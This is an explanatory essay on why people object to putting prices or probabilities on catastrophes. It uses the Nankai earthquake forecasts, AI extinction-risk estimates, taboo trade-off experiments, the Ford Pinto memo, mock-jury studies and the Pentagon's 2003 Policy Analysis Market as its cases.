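# Public Objections to Pricing Catastrophes or Giving Their Odds, and What They Do to AI Risk Estimates

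## What it means to price a catastrophe or state its odds, and why people object

A catastrophe estimate is a number for how likely a disaster is, how many people it would kill, or what it would cost. Regulators, insurers, economists and scientific panels produce these numbers to help society compare dangers and decide how much to spend on guarding against each. People who protest the numbers often object to the act of estimating as well as to the danger or the particular figure.

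In Japan, the government's Earthquake Research Committee publishes the probability that a very large earthquake will strike along the Nankai Trough, off the Pacific coast, within 30 years. At the start of 2025 its figure was about 80%. Critics suspected that the committee had inflated it by using a special model for this one trough. Later that year the committee published two figures, 60–90% or higher from a revised form of the special model and 20–50% from the model it uses for other regions. It said it could not determine which model was scientifically better. "We can't clearly say when it will happen," the committee's chair, Naoshi Hirata, told The Japan Times and other press. The change confused officials in the threatened districts, according to *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025), an article from the Japan Science and Technology Agency.

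### Pricing and giving odds

Pricing a catastrophe means putting its losses, including deaths, into money. Giving its odds means stating the probability that it will happen. An institution can do either without the other. Japan's disaster planners work with a worst case of 298,000 deaths and economic damage of up to 292 trillion yen. To combine the deaths and the damage into one total, a planner would need to assign a sum of money to each death. The usual choice is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total a group of people will pay for small cuts in risk that together should prevent one death.

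Analysts multiply probability by loss to get the expected loss. In many technical fields, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) notes, the word "risk" means this product. The expected loss therefore depends heavily on which probability is chosen. Suppose the Nankai earthquake would kill 298,000 people, which is too pessimistic because it is the worst-case toll. A 20% chance of the earthquake within 30 years gives an expected toll of about 60,000 deaths, and a 90% chance gives about 268,000.

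The same arithmetic applies to extinction. The mathematician Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could cut the chance of AI killing everyone by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of everyone alive. This calculation doesn't require putting a money value on a life, but the eight million is only as reliable as the 0.1%.

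### Where the odds come from

The simplest source of a probability is a count of past cases. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt found from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation, as the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay critical of AI extinction odds, points out. Car insurers still work this way, but they must decide which past drivers resemble a new customer. Statisticians call this group the reference class. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that choosing a different reference class might change an accident estimate by about 20%, which an insurer can tolerate.

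When failures of a whole system are too rare to count, engineers often count failures of its parts and multiply the resulting probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a factory hall with three safety valves, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is one in a billion. But the encyclopedia also notes that a single fire or maintenance mistake could destroy all three valves. If the chance of such a fire is 1 in 100,000, the danger is ten thousand times what the multiplication gave. The accuracy of such a model therefore depends on how completely its builder has listed the things that can go wrong.

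Another kind of probability, subjective probability, measures how strongly a person believes something. Someone can give a 50% chance that a meeting will waste their time without consulting records of past meetings. The only formal requirement is that a person's probabilities be consistent, so this person must also give a 50% chance that it won't. But if a forecaster gives a 17% chance to each of hundreds of different events, and about 17% of them happen, other people have a reason to trust the forecaster's next estimate.

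Official estimates often mix these sources. The record provides a short count of at least nine Nankai earthquakes since 684. The committee's higher figure also relies on a theory of how strain builds up between plates and on measurements of how far the ground rose at one port in three of those earthquakes. Someone also had to judge that three measurements were enough to use.

Human extinction has no frequency to count, because it has never happened and nobody could record it if it did. Forecasters have tried using similar events as a reference class, including the extinction of other animals, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people at once. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that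 a trend line through the deaths AI has caused so far would probably yield a very low chance of extinction, but that it would describe current technology and not the future systems people worry about. Without a count or an agreed model, forecasters can only give subjective probabilities. P(doom) is the informal name for someone's subjective probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster.

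Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions is not a reason to trust such a number. In their example, two forecasters both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, and so overstates a one-in-a-million danger ten thousand times over. Telling them apart with confidence from their scores would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another, so a habit of exaggerating rare disasters would never show up in anyone's record.

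### Four objections

Critics of catastrophe estimates make four complaints, often several in one breath:

- The weighing objection: it is wrong to put this loss on a scale at all.
- The basis objection: the number has no sound evidence or method behind it.
- The legitimacy objection: the estimator has no right to judge the risk, or accept it, on other people's behalf.
- The harm objection: the number will do damage, by causing fear, rewarding bad actors, excusing inaction or serving as marketing.

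People who make the weighing objection treat human life as a sacred value, something their community will not weigh against money or other ordinary goods. Explicitly weighing it against them is called a taboo trade-off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a probability calculus does not obviously express the moral difference between throwing a brick from a high building at a person and throwing one without checking whether anybody is below. Expected values also conflict with some preferences that seem reasonable. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one person has an expected toll of 0.001 deaths, while a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing fifty has an expected toll of 0.0005. By that calculation the second gamble is better, and a person who prefers the first because they especially want to avoid large disasters is mistaken. Yet a flat refusal to weigh lives is hard to live by. If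 everyone had an absolute right not to bear any added risk of death, nobody could drive a car through a town. The objection seems fairly strong as a demand that decision-makers consider more than the probability multiplied by the death toll, but weak as a ban on calculating.

People often raise the basis objection in arguments about AI. In September 2026 a researcher at the AI company Anthropic publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Gold (2026) answered that nobody has observed such an event and that no established field has a record of predicting one. Even people who give numbers concede some of this. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows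 how to give a sensible estimate".

The dispute rests on a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921 between risk, where one can calculate the odds, and uncertainty, where one cannot. Defenders of subjective probability reply that a person can always state a degree of belief. Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that doing so makes forecasters accountable, because others can track who turns out to be right. That is a good defence of forecasts about AI progress over the next few years but a weaker one of extinction odds, which nobody will ever score. The objection that these estimates lack a basis also has a limit. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development because of these numbers, and that doing so would probably raise the danger. A reader commenting under their essay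 asked how they could be confident of that if the estimates are so unreliable.

An institution's estimate or decision has legitimacy when the people affected accept that the institution had the right to make it and made it properly. This descriptive sense is close to that of the sociologist Max Weber, who held that authority rests on people's belief in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that philosophers also use the word for whether an authority is justified. People can be wrong to accept or reject an institution, so a public protest does not settle whether the objection behind it is sound.

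The philosopher Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, asks separately who should define a risk, who should evaluate it, and when it is acceptable to impose it on a society. Even an exact estimate of the risk's size would not answer these questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everyday risks are tolerable partly because people exchange them, as when drivers endanger their neighbours and accept the same danger from them. People who see no such exchange may object however good the estimate is. A departing employee's charge that AI companies are "gambling with our lives", which made the headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, is a complaint of this kind. But critics can also raise the legitimacy objection against cautious governments. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification,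 and that a forecaster's guess does not supply one.

The harm objection is a prediction about what people will do with a number, so evidence can count directly for or against it. People who raise it expect different harms. Gold endorses a complaint by the engineer Bryan Cantrill that technologists who talk this way are irresponsibly spreading fear. Others worry about distraction. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, says P(doom) is a distraction, and Harford remarks that the most dangerous risks are the ones people stop watching because they are busy worrying about something else. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, notes that extinction talk returned to the news just as AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. The timing alone is weak evidence that the talk is marketing because, as he also says,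 the concern is much older than the share offerings. A payment that depends on a disaster might also tempt somebody to cause one.

Low estimates can also do harm. Municipalities in the Japanese prefectures of Kumamoto and Hokkaido tried to attract businesses by advertising a lower earthquake risk than the Nankai region's. Major earthquakes then hit Kumamoto in 2016 and Hokkaido in 2018. Keiichi Ozawa described this in an investigation that The Japan Times (2020) carried in English.

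### Why the objections need different remedies

An institution that mistakes one objection for another will offer the wrong remedy. More data, a published range or an open account of the method can answer the basis objection, but none of these will persuade someone who thinks the weighing itself is wrong and wants the decision made on other grounds. The legitimacy objection calls for a change in who decides or whom they consult first. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that decisions about which AI risks society should accept must rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, likewise calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates and rules out leaving the matter to engineers. An institution can respond to the harm objection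 by taking more care over how it releases a number, or by withholding it.

Remedies can also conflict. When the Japanese committee debated its Nankai figure in 2012 and 2013, seismologists called the high number unscientific and wanted a low one, about 20%, beside it. Disaster-prevention experts resisted because they wanted to secure budgets, and one member feared that the low number would become the headline. The published summary left it out. When Ozawa asked for the minutes years later, the education ministry first told him that some of them did not exist, then released them with parts blacked out, explaining that the public would otherwise flood officials with phone calls. The committee had tried to prevent confusion, but it drew a complaint about secrecy in addition to the original one about science.

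A person can hold one of these objections without holding the others. The Cosmos Institute essay dismisses P(doom) as untestable but still holds that AI risk deserves attention. Someone else might find a 10% estimate credible and for that reason conclude that no company should be allowed to take the risk.

### Eliciting, publishing and acting

An institution can decline an estimate at three stages. It can refuse to ask for the number, obtain it but refuse to publish it, or publish it but refuse to act on it. One option that a ministry official gave the Japanese committee was to disclose no probability, which would have stopped the estimate at the second stage. Narayanan and Kapoor object at the third stage. They do not want governments to base policy on extinction forecasts, but they accept such forecasting as an academic activity and do not ask forecasters to stop publishing.

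Publishing a probability creates another problem, because people interpret the same number so differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic because her P(doom) was only 15%, which bewildered the experts.

Acting on a probability requires a risk threshold, a stated level above which an activity must stop or change. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly set their thresholds on what a system can do, as a stand-in for the likelihood and severity of harm, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). For one developer, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that the company had asked the public what level of risk people would accept.

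Institutions can also act without a number. Governments pay for pandemic preparation without an agreed probability for the next pandemic, as the Cosmos Institute points out, and they can fund several approaches at once or start with the cheapest reversible measures. Even a good number does not always help. Harford retells the story of a mainframe computer company whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but had not thought seriously about whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles.

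## Experiments on forbidden trade-offs and on juries that punish cost-benefit analysis

Psychologists have tested the weighing objection by describing a trade-off to people and measuring how angry it makes them. Legal scholars have run similar tests, asking mock jurors to judge companies that put a price on safety. These experiments explain much of the anger at pricing lives. They are weaker evidence of how people react when someone states the odds of a disaster, because the experimenters asked mostly about prices.

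### Why some comparisons offend

*Taboo Trade-offs* (Fiske and Tetlock, 1997) describes four sets of rules that people apply to different relationships. Under communal sharing, everyone in a group shares a benefit without keeping count, as with national defence. Under authority ranking, people defer to those above them. Under equality matching, they keep things even, as when each citizen gets one vote. Under market pricing, they compare things by ratio, usually in money.

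Which rules govern which things depends on the culture. People usually don't object to a trade-off between two things governed by the same rules. They take offence when somebody values a thing by the wrong rules, most of all when somebody applies market pricing to a communal relationship, such as the care of a child. Applying communal rules to something normally bought and sold bothers them less and may even seem kind.

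A parent who names a price for a child offends other people because, in their eyes, the parent has stopped behaving like one. Fiske and Tetlock put this as "to compare is to destroy". The difficulty of the comparison does not explain the offence, since apples and oranges are also hard to compare and nobody feels ashamed of choosing between them in a shop.

The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca proposed the closely related idea of protected values in the same year. *What's bad is easy* explains that somebody with a protected value follows a rule whatever the consequences. Such a person might refuse all genetically modified food, without asking which genes were modified or what the food costs. Neither idea requires people to live up to the rule. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) notes that people who say a value is infinitely important may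 still choose as if its importance were limited.

Officials with limited budgets have to make these trade-offs anyway. Fiske and Tetlock expect them to disguise the trade-off, delay it or pass it to someone else, and suspect that explaining it openly is politically the least effective tactic. Bet On It's *Tetlock and Taboo*, a blog post on Tetlock's research, describes a supporting study in which students judged politicians who gave different kinds of argument about abortion. The more fully politicians acknowledged the trade-off, the less their own side trusted them, and the other side gave them little credit. Only deeply ambivalent students preferred the fuller argument.

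### The hospital administrator

Tetlock and colleagues ran five experiments on thoughts that people consider off limits. The first used 127 undergraduates recruited from campus political groups between 1991 and 1994. The students rated five ordinary purchases, such as buying a house or paying a doctor, and nine that the researchers expected to offend, such as buying votes, organs or the right to adopt an orphan. The researchers combined anger, harsh judgments of character and the wish to punish into one outrage score. On a scale of 1 to 7, it averaged 4.48 for the taboo purchases and 2.68 for the ordinary ones. Libertarians and Marxists differed greatly, although both groups were small. The 12 libertarians hardly reacted to either kind of purchase, while the 14 Marxists disliked even some of the ordinary ones.

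The second experiment is closer to the choices that public institutions face. Its 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital administrator who could save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant. In one version the operation would cost $1,000,000 that the hospital could spend on equipment and doctors' salaries. In the other, only one liver was available and a six-year-old boy needed it just as badly. That second version is a tragic trade-off, a forced choice between two sacred values. Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and made it after long thought. The average outrage in each case was:

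| Robert's choice | Slow and difficult | Quick and easy |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny or money: spends the money elsewhere | 5.71 | 5.14 |
| Johnny or money: saves Johnny | 3.43 | 1.51 |
| Johnny or another boy: saves the other boy | 3.33 | 4.31 |
| Johnny or another boy: saves Johnny | 3.05 | 4.43 |

When Robert had to choose between Johnny's life and money, people were more outraged if he saved Johnny after long thought than if he saved him at once. When he had to choose between Johnny and another child, long thought made people less angry with him. People seem to have seen hesitation over money as a flaw in his character, and hesitation between two children as a sign that he took the decision seriously.

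The experiment has two limits that matter for catastrophe estimates. First, every slow decision was also a difficult one for Robert, so the results don't show whether participants objected to the time he took or to the difficulty he had. Second, Johnny is a named child who will die without the operation, while a regulator who uses the VSL prices small cuts in risk for people nobody can identify. The regulator's choice is much less painful to imagine, so the administrator's case probably overstates the anger such a regulator would face.

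Participants also showed what Tetlock and colleagues call moral cleansing, in which people reaffirm a value after encountering a thought that offends it. Those who had read about Johnny and the money were more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign than those who had read about the two boys, by 4.88 to 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Willingness was higher still, at 5.33, when Robert had agonised over the money. In the first experiment, liberals and conservatives were keener to campaign against a fictitious ballot measure on selling adoption rights if they had already rated the taboo purchases. Liberals who had done so averaged 5.68 rather than 4.35, and conservatives 5.46 rather than 4.48.

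The researchers allow two explanations. People may feel morally tainted by the thought and want to make up for it, or the story may have alerted them to a shortage of organs or to a political threat. The experiments could not separate these explanations. They also recorded what people said they would do, which is easier than doing it.

### Statistics that people refuse to use

In the next two experiments, a statistic caused the offence. The 199 undergraduates read about an insurance executive who had classed three towns as high risk, because 10% of their houses suffered fire or break-in damage each year, and three as low risk, because fewer than 1% did. Some students also learned that 85% of the people in the high-risk towns were Black. Among those students, the ones with liberal views on race agreed most strongly that the executive should charge the same price everywhere. They averaged 6.60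 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.94 for those with moderate views on race.

Liberal students said that the company should not use the figures even if they were true, and should not charge different prices even if doing so made more money. But they were no more inclined than other students to dispute the figures. Their reasons are the most useful part of this experiment because these students made a moral objection to a number without making the basis objection, and public arguments seldom separate the two so clearly.

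In the fourth experiment, 330 participants set the price themselves. They learned that the yearly chance of fire damage was 1 in 1,000, 1 in 500 or 1 in 100, depending on the neighbourhood, and that a fair profit required premiums of $100, $200 and $1,000. A uniform price would have to be $430. After quoting a price to a homeowner in the riskiest zone, some participants learned that 70% of the people there were Black. After learning this, 27 of 52 liberals lowered the price, as did 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives. Liberals cut it by $190 on average and everyone else by $22.

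Liberals who had used the tainted statistic also said they would do more for racial equality. They were more willing to help look for a missing student too, which had nothing to do with race. This fits poorly with the researchers' theory that people mainly repair the particular value they have violated. The researchers had also thought that people might feel less need for moral cleansing once they had corrected their price, but the order of correction and cleansing made no difference.

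In the fifth experiment, 225 undergraduates considered ways the life of Jesus might have gone differently, for instance if Joseph had not believed the angel and had left Mary. Christian fundamentalists' outrage averaged 5.40 for these suggestions and 3.31 for everyday ones with the same logic. The experiment involved no price or group statistic, so people can take offence at the mere suggestion that something sacred might easily have turned out otherwise.

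### When the outrage fades

Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. For example, Robert could say that the new equipment would save other children, which would make the trade-off a tragic one between some lives and others.

Redescribing markets in organs and adoption rights removed only some of the opposition to them. According to Bet On It, about 90% of the people Tetlock surveyed opposed such markets. Their main worries were that the rich would get all the organs and babies, and that the poor would sell out of desperation. Tetlock then asked them to suppose that the poor had vouchers, that everyone had a high guaranteed income and that every other method had failed. About 60% still objected. So roughly a third of the opponents dropped their objection, under conditions that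 no real government is likely to meet.

Framing an issue in terms of sacred values instead of consequences can also make people less willing to compromise and more open to outrage, according to studies described in *The Cost of Conviction*, the abstract of a symposium talk. An institution that redescribes its trade-off therefore competes with critics who describe it their own way. Whether the redescription is fair depends on the facts. The tragic version is more accurate if Robert's million dollars really would save other children. But if the money would go on salaries and save nobody, he is using the language of tragedy to avoid a reasonable complaint.

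Hanselmann and Tanner (2008), in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, put 84 students in Zurich in the decision-maker's place. Each student made one taboo, one tragic and one routine choice. In one taboo choice, a village president chose between flood protection and a facelift for the village square. On seven-point scales, students rated the taboo choices easiest, with an average difficulty of 2.34, compared with 2.89 for a routine choice between job offers and 5.25 for the tragic choices. But they rated the taboo choices slightly more upsetting than the job offers, at 3.28 to 2.90. Hanselmann and Tanner conclude that a sacred value can work as a shortcut by ruling out one option.

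The averages hide a difference between the two taboo stories. The flood choice was very easy (1.83) but less upsetting than the job offers (2.58). The choice involving safety at work was upsetting (3.98) but about as difficult as the job offers (2.85). Neither choice was clearly both easier and more upsetting than the job offers, although Hanselmann and Tanner report the expected pattern from a second experiment with better scales. The ease is the more useful finding here because it may help explain why a question that is hard for an agency with a fixed budget seems simple to protesters.

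### The Ford Pinto memo

The best-known case of a company pricing lives is a memo that Ford's safety engineers wrote in 1973. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, had proposed stricter rules on fuel leaks, and Ford wanted to show that the cost would exceed the benefit. The public learned of the figures from *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage Associated with the Static Rollover* (1977), Mother Jones magazine's reprint of part of the memo. The engineers estimated that the change would prevent 180 burn deaths, 180 serious burns and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. They valued each death at $200,000, each injury at $67,000 and each vehicle at $700, for a total benefit of $49.5 million. They put the cost of fitting an $11 part to 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks at $137 million.

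In 1991, the law professor Gary Schwartz corrected the popular story that Ford used this calculation to decide that letting its Pinto customers burn was cheaper than fixing their cars. According to the legal blog Overlawyered's summary of his findings, the memo was about American cars in general, not Pintos or even Fords in particular. The printed calculation supports this, since no single model sold 11 million cars a year and the heading refers to a rollover test, while the Pinto was notorious for catching fire when hit from behind. Ford's engineers based the $200,000 figure on NHTSA's own 1972 estimate. These facts don't settle whether Ford should have designed the Pinto's fuel tank differently.

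The correction did not spread widely. In 2000, nine years after Schwartz's article, the legal scholar MacCoun still wrote in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that Ford had used a benefit-cost analysis to reject a change costing $11 per Pinto.

A critic who had read the memo correctly could still have objected that $200,000 was too little. With the other figures unchanged, the benefits of the $11 part exceed its cost at any value above about $690,000 per death. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, explains how economists get a higher number. If workers accept an extra $910 a year for a job with a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death, then 10,000 of them together receive $9.1 million for one expected death. The US Department of Transportation adopted that figure in 2013. It comes to about $1.7 million in 1973 prices, and at that value the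 benefits are more than twice the cost. By later standards, then, the calculation that outraged people gave the wrong answer because it priced life too low.

### Mock jurors and the company that did the sums

The economist Viscusi thinks that American juries have punished carmakers for analysing risk at all. His *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000) cites a Los Angeles jury that ordered General Motors in 1999 to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages, a penalty added to the victims' compensation. Passengers had been severely burned in a Chevrolet Malibu, and GM had analysed the risk of such fires and the cost of design changes. In another case, a six-year-old boy died when the rear door of a Chrysler minivan opened in a crash, and the jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. A new latch would have cost 50 cents per vehicle plus $100,000 for tooling. Viscusi suggests that jurors in such cases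 compare the 50 cents with one child's death, and ignore how unlikely the accident was and how many vehicles would need the part.

Real trials differ in too many ways to show that the analysis caused the award, so Viscusi ran an experiment. Almost 500 people eligible for jury service read about a carmaker that had decided against improving a car's electrical system, and people later burned to death. In some versions the company had done no cost-benefit analysis, and in others it had done one that valued each life at a different amount, up to $4 million. Each person read one version and said whether they would award punitive damages, and how much.

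Viscusi writes in the published abstract that even a sound risk analysis did not make punitive damages against the company less likely, but in his working-paper abstract he writes that analysis made them more frequent. Baron and Gurmankin, in *Cost-benefit analysis can increase trust in decision makers*, describe the increase as slight and note that about 90% of participants awarded punitive damages overall. That left little room for the rate to rise, and different people read each version, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

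The result for the amounts awarded was clearer and stranger, because mock jurors made the company pay more when it had put a higher value on a life. Viscusi and his critics explain this by anchoring, the habit of starting from whatever number is at hand. A company that valued life generously, as regulators do, had given the jurors a larger number to start from. The larger awards are not evidence that the higher value made anyone angrier.

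Baron and Gurmankin's own experiments found the opposite. In the first experiment, 95 people compared pairs of companies or agencies that had made the same decision about a $50 safety device. The first of each pair had looked only at the cost, while the second had also found out how many injuries the device would prevent. People trusted the second more. When neither had installed the device and injuries followed, the average fine per injury was $504,000 for the first and $440,000 for the second. Trust rose further when the second had compared the device with other safety features, even among people who disagreed with the decision. After correcting for chance, Baron and Gurmankin found only two participants who reliably trusted the fuller analysis less.

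The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Baron and Gurmankin compared the careful company with one that looked only at cost, which is hard to like. They also showed people both companies side by side, a comparison that a jury rarely sees. And their careful company worked out the cost of preventing each injury and asked whether the money would prevent more injuries elsewhere, without ever putting a dollar value on an injury or a death. Most people appear to accept that kind of reasoning. An institution that expects a taboo reaction could often present its choice this way, although it would still need a price on life to decide how much to spend in total.

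MacCoun accepts Viscusi's results but doubts his explanation. Viscusi blames hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. But all of his participants knew about the deaths, and only the company's reasoning varied. MacCoun thinks the jurors' values may differ from risk analysts' on what makes conduct blameworthy. He also warns that experiments like this can show that a bias exists but not how large it is in a real trial, where jurors deliberate together. In a follow-up experiment reported in *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi (2002) found that mock jurors again punished companies for balancing risk against cost, but that the awards depended on how a company presented its analysis.

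If Viscusi is right that juries punish cost-benefit analysis, companies have a reason not to do it. He argues that this happened at General Motors. In the 1970s and 1980s all the big American carmakers analysed the costs and risks of safety features in detail. In 2014 GM recalled cars with a faulty ignition switch that had caused at least thirteen deaths, and the 315-page report it commissioned mentioned no safety study of the switch or of anything else. GM had even told its staff to avoid the word "defect". That instruction fits his account, but a company afraid of lawsuits would have had reason to discourage the word whatever juries thought of cost-benefit analysis. Viscusi wants the law to protect companies that study risks honestly, and AI companies that estimate the chance of a catastrophe may face similar legal risks.

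### From prices to odds

None of these researchers asked people to react to a stated probability of AI catastrophe. The closest test was the insurance experiment, in which participants set prices using explicit odds of fire. Many liberals changed their prices when they learned who would pay them, so they were objecting to how an insurer would use the odds. People angry at the Pentagon's 2003 plan for terrorism futures also objected to how probabilities would be used, in their case to let traders profit.

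A bare estimate, such as a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, doesn't trade lives for money. According to Fiske and Tetlock's account, it should offend people less than putting a price on lives, and those who dislike it may have other reasons, such as doubting the evidence. It becomes a taboo trade-off when somebody adds that the profits justify the risk. If a company instead says that AI will cure fatal diseases, it is presenting a tragic trade-off, and Tetlock's work suggests that some people would then be less angry. They could still ask why the company should make that choice for them, whereas participants had no reason to question Robert's right to decide who got the liver, since his job at the hospital gave him that right.

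## The Pentagon's Policy Analysis Market, 2003

In July 2003 the US Defense Department cancelled a planned market in which traders would have bet on political, economic and military conditions in eight Middle Eastern countries. The Policy Analysis Market, or PAM, was a prediction market, so its contracts would have paid out if an event happened, and observers could have read their prices as probabilities. Two senators told the press that it would let people bet on terrorist attacks, and the department dropped it the next day. People were reacting to odds in this case, unlike in most of the taboo trade-off experiments, although the odds would have come from bets made with money.

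### What DARPA had planned

DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for speculative research, began paying for work on prediction markets in 2001. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who helped design the Policy Analysis Market (PAM), writes in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* that such markets had already beaten rival forecasts of elections, printer sales and the weather. He is the main source on what PAM's builders intended. Net Exchange, the company in charge, won an initial grant of $100,000 and then a two-year contract planned at $750,000.

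The countries were Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. For each one, traders would predict military activity, political instability, economic growth, US military activity and US financial involvement, quarter by quarter. They would also predict some wider figures, including world trade, American military casualties and Western casualties from terrorism. This came to about a hundred basic markets. The designers had hoped to cover the whole world, but the Economist Intelligence Unit, which was to judge afterwards how unstable each country had been, charged too much.

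The stakes were small. Hanson says the team limited bets to a few tens of dollars, while *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence* (Looney 2004) gives a ceiling of $100. A market maker, a program that always quotes a price, would take the other side of every bet, so traders would not need to find each other. Such a program loses money on average to traders who have information its prices don't yet reflect. Net Exchange had set aside $50,000 for these losses, which were in effect what the government would pay for the information.

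It is unclear how well this would have worked. In an early trial, a dozen students made only about a dozen real-money trades over a few days, which Hanson calls a serious failure. The team then tested a new design in the laboratory, where six traders set 255 prices in five minutes, and found the market maker more accurate than the alternatives. A commenter on the economics blog Econlib (2005) still doubted that PAM had been close to opening, because its website consisted of five plain pages with nothing about who would hold the deposits or settle disputes. Hanson replied that the team had a tested prototype and was a month away from its first hundred users.

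### How a price becomes a probability

Suppose a contract pays $1 if Jordan's monarchy falls. To a trader who puts the chance at 40%, the contract is worth 40 cents on average, so buying it at 30 cents or selling it at 50 looks profitable. Trading moves the price until nobody with money to spare sees a bargain. If the price settles at 35 cents, the implied probability is about 35%. This is only a rough estimate, because richer traders move the price more and cautious traders buy only at a discount to their own estimate.

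PAM would also have let people bet on combinations of events. Its website gave an example, which Looney reproduces, about the coming war in Iraq and the Jordanian monarchy. Each price in the body of this table is for a contract that pays $1 if both events happen:

| | Iraqi regime outlasts a month of fighting | Iraqi regime falls sooner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's monarchy falls | $0.30 | $0.05 | $0.35 |
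| Jordan's monarchy survives | $0.20 | $0.45 | $0.65 |
| Total | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

Market prices imply a 50% chance that the Iraqi regime lasts the month, a 30% chance that it lasts and the monarchy falls, and a 5% chance that it collapses and the monarchy falls. The chance that the monarchy falls is therefore 60% (0.30 / 0.50) if the regime lasts and 10% (0.05 / 0.50) if it collapses. A trader can bet on the 60% directly with a conditional contract that costs 60 cents, pays $1 if the regime lasts and the monarchy falls, and refunds the 60 cents if the regime collapses within the month.

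The designers most wanted to use contracts conditional on policies. One of their questions was how moving American troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect stability there. Suppose a contract on serious unrest trades at 20 cents on condition that the troops leave and 30 cents on condition that they stay. Withdrawal might still not cut the chance of unrest by ten percentage points, because Washington might withdraw only if the kingdom were already calm. Traders would then expect less unrest after a withdrawal even if the withdrawal itself did nothing. More trading would not solve this problem, because prices can be good forecasts without measuring what the policy causes.

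### The cancellation

Charles Polk, the president of Net Exchange, built the PAM website. In the faint background of a sample screen he included two colourful examples, the assassination of Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a missile attack by North Korea. DARPA had used a similar example in May 2003, when it described FutureMAP, the programme that included PAM, to Congress in terms of predicting a biological attack on Israel.

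In 2002 DARPA had put the programme in an office run by John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former aide to President Reagan. The same office was developing Total Information Awareness, an unpopular system for searching commercial databases that held information on millions of Americans. By the summer of 2003 the Senate, though not the House, had voted to stop the office's funding because of privacy concerns.

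On 28 July Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, both Democrats, held a press conference about the market. *Learning from Terrorism Markets* (Meirowitz and Tucker, 2004) reports that newspapers responded the next day with phrases such as "unbelievably stupid" and "grotesque". DARPA did not publicly defend the programme, and the Pentagon cancelled it later that day. Hanson complains that before the cancellation nobody in Congress asked whether the accusations were true or whether the team could remove the offending parts.

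According to Hanson, Poindexter resigned the day after the cancellation. The dated headlines in *Press Coverage of the Policy Analysis Market* suggest he left later. Broadcasters reported on 31 July that he would resign, and on 13 August a news agency still described his departure as upcoming. The government ended all of his office's research about two months after it cancelled the market.

Hanson says that the senators were wrong to claim that people would bet on individual terrorist attacks, and the list of planned markets supports him. Looney adds that the official list did not include assassinations. But the team had left a few miscellaneous contracts undecided, and it did plan a market in casualties from terrorism, so a critic could rightly say that some traders would profit if more people died. Hanson later defended betting on individual attacks too. *Terrorism Futures* (Peter, 2005),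 a post on an investor's blog, reports his argument that markets might have some value in predicting specific features of attacks, though far less than in predicting how changes to the homeland security budget would affect the harm from terrorism.

### The objections, at small stakes and large

The most serious objection was that the market would pay people to commit murder. Somebody could buy contracts on an attack, carry it out and collect. PAM limited bets, so the gains would have been small. At 5 cents a contract, $100 buys 2,000 contracts, which pay $2,000 after the attack. An attacker with more money to invest could make more by betting against shares. Looney notes that American shares fell 2.8% after President Kennedy's assassination and 4.9% after the September 2001 attacks, so anyone who had bet on a fall would have gained. This is a good answer for PAM, but only because it capped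 bets. Without the cap, a contract on a single death would be far more tempting than shares, because it multiplies the stake by twenty while a share index moves by a few per cent.

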